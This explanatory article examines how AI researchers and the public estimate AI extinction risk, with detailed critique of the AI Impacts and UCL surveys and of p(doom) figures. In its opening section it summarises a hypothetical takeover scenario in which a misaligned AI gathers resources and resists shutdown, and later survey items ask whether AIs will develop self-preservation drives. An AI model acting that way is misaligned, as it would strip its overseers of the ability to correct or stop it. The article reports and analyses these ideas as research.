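# The credibility of AI safety, and expert and public opinion on AI extinction risk

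## How credibility and opinion about AI extinction risk are measured

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause the death of every human. According to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the debate about superhuman AI began in online forums in the 1990s. It has since reached governments, newspapers and pollsters. AI researchers have estimated the likelihood of extinction in large surveys, and the public has answered related questions in national polls. The results are easy to misread because "the risk" means different things in different questions, and because people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't.

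### The claim

The argument begins with the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and cannot fully predict what a trained system will do. It may pursue a goal that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that some 30 governments support, gives an example: researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure matters little in a game. But suppose a misaligned system plans, hacks and persuades better than any person, and its owners have connected it to the internet and to money. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may gather resources and resist shutdown. In this scenario, people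 cannot stop it, and they all die, either because they stand in its way or because it uses up something they need to live.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this scenario doesn't require a conscious or hostile machine. It also argues that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish extinction, because human populations live far apart and some would adapt. Establishing extinction requires a separate argument that intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. The optimists in the L.A. Times article particularly doubt that these would fail. They expect people to notice problems and fix them, as they did with the Y2K bug, and they think that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

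### Safety, extinction and existential risk

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes ordinary engineering, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, but the dispute over its credibility is mostly about catastrophe and loss of control. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path for people to regain it. This includes cases where systems actively undermine the controls on them and cases where people passively cede control.

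An existential risk threatens either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Joe Carlsmith adopts this definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Extinction risk is narrower and covers only outcomes in which every human dies. Existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an irreversible collapse, after which the survivors can never restore a viable civilisation, and a permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in material comfort, but have no say over where civilisation goes and cannot regain it. Someone may think extinction far-fetched and disempowerment quite likely, so if a survey question joins the two with an "or", the answer does not show which one the respondent had in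 mind.

### One number, several meanings

p(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. No standard method for calculating it exists, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025); each figure is one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to align and how well governments will respond.

People who give the same probability of AI catastrophe can mean different things. For example, Anna, Ben and Carla might all say 10%. Anna means that everyone will be dead within ten years. Ben means that at some point in the next century people will permanently lose power to AI systems, though most of them may go on living comfortably. Carla thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). If asked for the probability given that superhuman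 AI arrives, she would say 20%. Some public figures specify what they mean. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave his estimate for human extinction within the next decade.

People can also give different p(doom) estimates when they expect similar outcomes. Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people who worry about AI should drop the term, and a reader's comment under his essay gives an example. Alice says 90% because she counts humanity losing power to AI, while Bob says 5% because he counts only AI killing everyone. Both think the loss of power is very likely, and neither much expects AI to kill everyone.

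One person can give several probabilities for an AI catastrophe, depending on which outcome they are estimating. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He put the probability that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%, made up of 22 points for takeover, 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist could fairly report any of these as his p(doom), but none is strictly a probability of extinction, since by "most humans" he meant more than half. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

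Christiano's figures assume that people will try to prevent the outcome. He wrote that his 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid takeover. A person's p(doom) can therefore fall because she has stopped believing in the danger, or because she still believes in it but thinks the precautions are working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, would rather not exchange these numbers at all. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests asking people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction.

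### Four measures of credibility

Credibility can mean at least four things. Belief is whether people think the danger is real and how likely they think it is. Trust is whether they consider the people giving the warning honest and competent, or self-interested and foolish. Scientific acceptance is shown by other researchers publishing the work, citing it and hiring those who do it. Influence is shown by effects on decisions, such as laws, budgets and whether a company delays a product.

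Belief in a warning, trust in the person giving it, its scientific acceptance and its influence can change separately. Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam will fail. Cracks appear in the wall, and more residents believe her. The same week, the local paper reports that her firm would win the repair contract, and they trust her less. Scientific acceptance of her warning rises when other engineers check her calculations and find them sound, but her influence doesn't change, because the council has no money and does nothing.

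AI companies are in a position similar to the engineer's when their staff warn about the companies' own products. The L.A. Times mentions that cynics suspect the biggest firms of playing up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out newer competitors. A reader can share that suspicion and still become more worried about AI.

Scientists can also think a question is worth studying while expecting the answer to be no. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same review, has a whole section on loss of control, although experts' views of it range from implausible to likely.

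### The wording of questions

Surveys can ask about a named risk (a prompted question) or let respondents name whatever worries them (an unprompted question). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used both in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, giving researchers a list of possible harms to click and a blank box in which to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Prompting tends to raise the share of people who report a concern, because the question suggests the idea and agreeing takes no effort. Unprompted answers understate how many people believe in a risk, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still write "jobs" if job losses seem nearly certain and close at hand. Unprompted questions measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, and a risk that voters believe in but rank low may never affect their choice of candidate.

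Framing, the choice of words, context and emphasis in a question or news story, can change people's answers even when it logically should not. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used two forms of its forecasting questions. One form asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other asked for the probability that the event would happen by a given year. The answers differed even though both forms draw on the same belief, and nobody has established which form gives more accurate forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents, which at least lets them measure how much the wording matters.

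Survey questions about AI extinction risk can sound alike but measure different beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, asked respondents for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It also asked how far they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the probability at 1% can strongly agree about the priority, because a 1% chance of everyone dying is a serious risk. The share who agree therefore does not show how many people expect extinction.

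*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and that probability multiplied by the consequences. When a pollster asks whether AI "is an extinction risk", two respondents with the same probability estimate may therefore answer differently, one saying yes because the chance is above zero and the other saying no because it is small.

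O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The objection has merit, and Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. But asking researchers an open question about their greatest worry is no substitute, because it doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

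### Who answers

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on what counts as an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey. Of these, 7,595 (7.6%) started it, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. The team reports the 7.6% figure.

A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if the people who reply differ from those who do not, which is a form of selection bias. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 researchers fear extinction from AI. If 16% of them and 7% of the others reply, the survey collects 160 fearful replies and 630 others, so the fearful share appears to be about 20% instead of 10%. If both groups reply at a rate of 8%, the result is correct. The survey may also underestimate the share, if fearful researchers are less likely to reply. The surveyor sees only the replies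 and usually cannot tell whether the two groups replied at different rates.

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. Many polls instead use opt-in online panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. The pollster picks panel members to match the country's mix of age, sex, region and education, and weights the answers to improve the match. Weighting cannot fully correct for whatever makes a person join a panel. Panels also contain people who click without reading. If 6 in every 100 respondents choose at random between yes and no, they add 3 points of "yes". This hardly matters on a question that splits the country evenly, but a belief held by 2% of careful respondents would show up as nearly 5%.

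The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. For 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 points either way. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. The margin on the difference between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, so a rise from 40% to 43% may be due to chance. The margin does not include errors from slanted wording or selection bias, and for an opt-in panel its validity depends on the weighting having worked.

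### Mean and median

If five people put the probability of extinction at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 80%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 19.2%. The mean is higher mostly because of the 80% answer. If that person had said 20% instead, the mean would be 7.2% and the median would still be 5%.

"Experts see a 19% chance", "the typical expert sees a 5% chance" and "two in five experts see at least a 10% chance" would all be accurate headlines about these five people. The median describes the typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how worried a very worried minority is. A cautious government might want that, but a few extreme or careless answers can change the mean a lot. Because people tend to give round numbers, the median can stay at 5% through several surveys and then jump to 10% when only a few answers change.

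### What would count as gain or loss

The clearest sign of growing belief in AI extinction risk would be higher answers to a survey question repeated with the same wording, type of sample and method, if the rise exceeded the margin of error for the difference. The evidence would be stronger if answers also rose among people with no stake in the matter, and if more people mentioned the risk unprompted. Growing trust would show in more people thinking that those giving the warnings are honest and know their subject. Scientific acceptance grows when researchers outside the AI safety community test its claims and build on them. Influence grows when governments and companies make decisions that require them to give something up, and keep to those decisions after news coverage fades.

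AI safety would have lost credibility if people gave lower answers when asked the same questions again, if outside researchers dismissed the work as unscientific, if funders and officials dropped the subject, or if more people attributed the warnings to self-interest. Any of these changes would be reasonable if predicted events did not happen by their stated dates. A falling p(doom) does not by itself show a loss of credibility, because confidence in safeguards can also lower it.

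A burst of press coverage, a single poll with new wording or a famous person's p(doom) should count as only weak evidence that credibility has risen or fallen. The four measures can also move in different directions. After a serious AI accident, for example, belief in the danger might rise while trust in the companies that had warned of it collapsed. Averaging the two and reporting no change would be wrong, because the risk would have become more credible and some of the people warning about it less so.

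## AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The best-known figures for how many AI researchers believe AI poses an existential risk come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, led all four of its surveys of researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first became the 16th "most discussed" scientific paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method that Grace published in October 2025. Almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so answers to them can be compared over eight years.

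### Who answered

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at a leading one. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at either NeurIPS or ICML, two machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and the number of responses nearly quadrupled.

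| Survey | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

The 2016 counts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers and found email addresses for 92% of them, but 1,607 of those addresses bounced. In a pilot, they offered one small group $50 to take part and another nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone the money. They described the subject vaguely in the invitation and sent at least four reminders. To keep the survey short, they gave each respondent a random selection of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers.

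AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts discarded replies from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 of the 2,052. The 2023 survey may also include replies from people invited by mistake, because AI Impacts gathered addresses in a similar way that year. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

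### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered extinction risk in two places. Respondents were first asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will one day exist. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, each respondent got one of three direct questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The three questions differed in the cause or the time span.

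| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question: share given to "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General question: future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control question: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Century question: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the impact question, which has respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they give to disaster leaves less for the other four. Someone who expects people to survive but lose power may also count that as "on balance bad" instead of as a disaster.

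The 51% comes from the control question, the only one with a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the mean answer to the control question was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general question. The 95% margin on that difference is about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

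On the impact question, one respondent in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome, which helps to lift the mean above the median. Many optimists and pessimists gave some probability to the opposite extreme. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. Of those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

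In the same survey, Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on. They also rated eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and judged the least likely to be acting to gain power, a trait on which much of the argument that AI could cause extinction depends.

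Fifty-five percent also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. So a researcher may accept that alignment is a serious technical problem, give catastrophe a 5% chance, and still think most people who worry about AI are confused.

### Whether belief in the risk rose

Concern about extinction risk showed no overall rise between 2022 and 2023. On the general question, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% and the median stayed at 5%. On the control question, the mean fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%. On the impact question, the mean fell clearly, from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. The lack of a rise is surprising, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk had all appeared since the previous survey. However, only 149 people answered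 the general question in 2022, so that year's mean could be off by 3 or 4 points from sampling alone.

For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the identically worded general question. The median has doubled since 2023, and the mean has risen by 2.1 points. If half of the respondents got this question, as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as before, the 95% margin of error on the difference in means would also be about 2.1 points, so the rise in the mean would be borderline statistically significant.

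A small shift in answers could double the median because more than 40% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, and a change in who answered might explain some of the rise.

Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across 1,489 answers to the three direct questions combined. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports the same mean, rounded to 18%, and a median of 10%. The 51% is not comparable with the 38% from 2023, because the 38% comes from the impact question.

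Concern about other dangers fell slightly over the same period. The share of respondents who thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% in 2023 to 83% in 2024, and the share for manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. In 2024, 46% had this level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Support for giving safety research more priority barely changed, from 70% to 72%, and respondents remained split over whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

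On this evidence, researchers' belief in the risk rose only slightly, if at all, by the end of 2024, and it certainly did not double. The answers date from December 2024, so they can't reflect researchers' reactions to events in 2025 or 2026.

The spread of the answers has drawn as much comment as the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so a layperson has no expert consensus to trust. A reader commented on the essay that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies. Hanania is right that no consensus exists, but that also counts against claims that experts agree the danger is negligible.

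### When machines will match people

AI Impacts also asks when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, then average all the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If Anna's curve gives 80% by 2040 and Ben's gives 20%, their combined headline date is 2040, although neither of them puts the probability at 50% for that year.

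A second set of questions is about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, so it moved by one year in the first six years of the series and by thirteen in the next one. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059; small corrections to its code and data later made it 2060.)

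The gap between the two columns makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they list some possibilities. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents given the occupation version had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before answering, and going through concrete jobs may have made automation seem further off. The word "occupation", unlike "task", may have made some respondents think of physical work. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

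The forecasts also depended on whether respondents gave a year or a probability. In 2023, those who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities reached 50% at 34 years. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally, and its combined forecast of 2047 lies between their answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI Impacts Survey* that the definition sets a very high bar, since "every task" includes physical ones and the machines must be cheaper as well as better.

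Framing effects this large make any single date almost worthless as a forecast. The shift between surveys is more trustworthy, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time. Researchers clearly came to expect powerful AI sooner, since even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

The researchers didn't become much more afraid of high-level machine intelligence, though, and their views on what would follow it hardly changed either. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching that level.

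### The charge of leading questions

In January 2024, many newspapers reported the 2023 results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Critics responded in articles such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part in the survey. He objected that many of its questions came from the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe.

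In the impact question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which some researchers doubt. But this assumption can't have pushed the numbers up, because answers to the direct questions, which leave it out, were higher. As for question order, AI Impacts says that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. It had also tested the questions by having people read them aloud and explain how they understood them.

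None of this removes the effect of prompting, and a researcher who has never thought about extinction can easily answer 5%.

The format of a question could greatly affect the answers. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability of an AI catastrophe in two ways. The estimates were almost a million times lower when they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

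Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. To her knowledge, nobody has replicated the effect.

Her first point deals with careless rounding, but the objection stands because we still don't know what AI researchers would say after reading about lightning. Respondents answered all four of the 2023 questions in percentages, so agreement across the questions can't show whether the "1 in X" version would change their answers. AI Impacts could find out by giving that version to a random part of its next sample.

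### Whether worried researchers answered more often

In 2023, 15% of the researchers who received an invitation answered, and in 2024 about 10% did. AI Impacts defends the 2023 response rate as normal. Hamilton (2003) analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but rates near 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

The FAQ also compares AI Impacts' 15% response rate, which counts everyone who entered any answer, with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. The 4% leaves out respondents they dropped from their analysis, so the fair comparison is with their 7.6%. By the stricter count, AI Impacts' rate for 2024 was 8%.

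Self-selection can have a very large effect, whatever the response rate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The surveys also differed in other ways, including date and answer format, but the audience's interest in the subject probably explains much of the gap.

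AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping risk out of the invitation, and its FAQ reports several checks on the 2023 data:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped those questions was among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.
- Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace takes this as a rough ceiling on the share of respondents from the AI safety community, who she agrees are probably keener to take part.
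- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little also gave a median of 5% on the direct questions. People with no interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it.
- Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

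The third check is the most convincing. It still compares respondents with other respondents, however, and cannot show what the 85% would have said.

On the impact question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose only half of all the invited researchers held that view. The survey would still have produced 58% if about 17% of that half had responded and 13% of the other half. A difference in response rates that small is quite possible, so the true median could easily be somewhat below 5%.

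Suppose that only one researcher in ten, rather than the 38% in the survey, really puts the chance at 10% or more. Then about 57% of these worried researchers must have answered the survey, compared with only 10% of everyone else. That is hard to believe when the invitation did not mention risk. Participation bias may well have shifted the exact figures, but it can't plausibly explain the large minority who see a substantial danger.

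Bias could also make the forecast dates for powerful AI too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts ran the checks in its FAQ on the 2023 answers, so they are less reassuring about 2024, when fewer people replied and the median went up.

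### Forecasting skill, funders and the word "extinction"

Grace and colleagues report evidence against their own respondents' forecasting skill. The respondents' answers differ so much that most of them must be wrong, and small changes in wording change the results. Grace argues that the surveys are still worth doing because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to worry less, but the surveys show that it is false. This finding holds even if the forecasts are poor, because it concerns what researchers believe. There is a separate dispute about whether the researchers' probabilities are also evidence about the danger itself.

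Some critics suspect the survey's sponsors of wanting alarming results. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* described Grace as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI extinction. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder. She adds that much of the survey's funding goes to respondents, and that spending about $100,000 to reduce bias would be an odd way to please a funder who wanted biased results. In 2022 she sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the institute, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though this was not a careful experiment.

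Her answer about funders addresses only part of the problem, because someone who sincerely fears AI could slant a survey without being paid to. The better safeguards let other people check the work. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, and the 2016 and 2023 papers were both published in journals. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts with new methods. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which announced his report, says that anyone can use his code to do the same. These safeguards make it unlikely that the results are dishonest. But people who take extinction seriously still chose the questions, and a different team might have asked fewer about it.

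AI Impacts is least able to answer the objection that its results don't isolate the risk of extinction. Newspapers reported a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but none of the four questions asked about extinction alone. Grace concedes that she can't tell how much of the probability is for extinction. She has some evidence that it may be a small part, since a number of respondents commented on other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. The distinction may not matter for some policy decisions, but AI Impacts would have to ask about extinction separately to learn how likely researchers think it is.

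## Surveys that ask researchers about their worries and reasons

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely a named outcome was. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers which one thing worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. This result and AI Impacts' medians of 5% and 10% can both be right because the questions were different.

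### The worries that researchers name

The UCL team found its respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team collected 43,325 AI papers from January 2020 to February 2024, listed their 165,226 authors and invited a random selection of them. The list included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects, so it was broader than AI Impacts' list of authors published at leading venues. The team offered no payment and ran the survey only in English. Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

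The open question drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories for the whole set and allowed up to three per answer. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

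| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, with about 126 answers. Its share depends on how the team defined the category. One person feared that humans would eventually lose power as AI systems became more capable, and the team filed that under disempowerment. AI Impacts' direct questions would have included that outcome if it were permanent and severe. Another person wrote that AGI is approaching and we aren't ready in terms of safety, and the team filed that under safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means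 AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, though the UCL team left it undefined.) Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because some answers fall into several of these categories and many worries about alignment aren't about catastrophe.

Even 12% is well below the nearly 25% who mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come from how people deploy it. Some of the answers strongly support this conclusion. More respondents named hype than existential risk, and one, whose worry the team classified as malicious use, volunteered that rogue superintelligence was not the problem.

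But with 51 categories, almost any single worry gets a small share. Privacy got only 4% in the same table, and nobody would conclude that it is a fringe concern among AI researchers. The team also found that 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which fits poorly with the "normal technology" reading.

### A 10% risk that isn't the main worry

A researcher who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance may still name a more certain harm, such as misinformation, as their main worry. If ten such researchers answered both surveys, AI Impacts would report a median of 10%, while the UCL team might find that none named existential risk.

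So the two results are compatible, but together they are a little strange. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least 38% of respondents gave a 10% or higher chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the UCL respondents held the same views, fewer than one in ten of those who saw a risk that high named existential risk as their main worry (3.4 / 38 ≈ 0.09), or fewer than one in three using the broadest count of 12%. Yet a 10% chance of everyone dying is worse than the certainty of more fake news by almost any measure of harm.

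One possible explanation is that people worry about what is near and likely rather than about remote disasters, even ones they believe in. Another, which critics of prompted questions suspect, is that researchers produce the 10% figure only when asked for a number and never think about it again. The UCL sample is also broader and may be less concerned. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, could separate these explanations.

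The open question records only each person's top concern, so it doesn't distinguish a researcher who ranks extinction second from one who thinks it's nonsense. A probability question can distinguish them, but it can't show whether a belief affects what a researcher works on or how she votes.

O'Donovan and colleagues complain that probability questions hide uncertainty, and a poll in the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet gives this some support. The newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a further group said too little is known to make an estimate.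 A median of these replies has to leave out that last group. Open questions hide uncertainty too, though, because an answer like "human extinction" doesn't indicate how confident the respondent is.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 researchers how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. He also invited people from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded his study, and they account for most of the safety researchers in the sample.

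| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
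| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Field describes two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. In the first cluster, people who expect AIs to have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, people who expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tend to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore partly about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be, since it hardly makes sense to ask whether something like a spreadsheet will resist being switched off.

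The beliefs in each cluster do go together, but it is less clear whether researchers form two distinct camps. Field looked at correlations between pairs of statements, which would also appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two views. For most of the disputed statements, the average answer was close to the middle of the five-point scale.

The most quoted result is that 78% of the experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper has 77%). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, assuming that everyone answered both. The two views are consistent, because a researcher can think that the field should take a 1% risk seriously and that people who talk about 50% are exaggerating. The 78% result therefore shows that most of these researchers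 accept catastrophic risk as a proper subject for their profession, which is closer to scientific acceptance than to belief in the danger.

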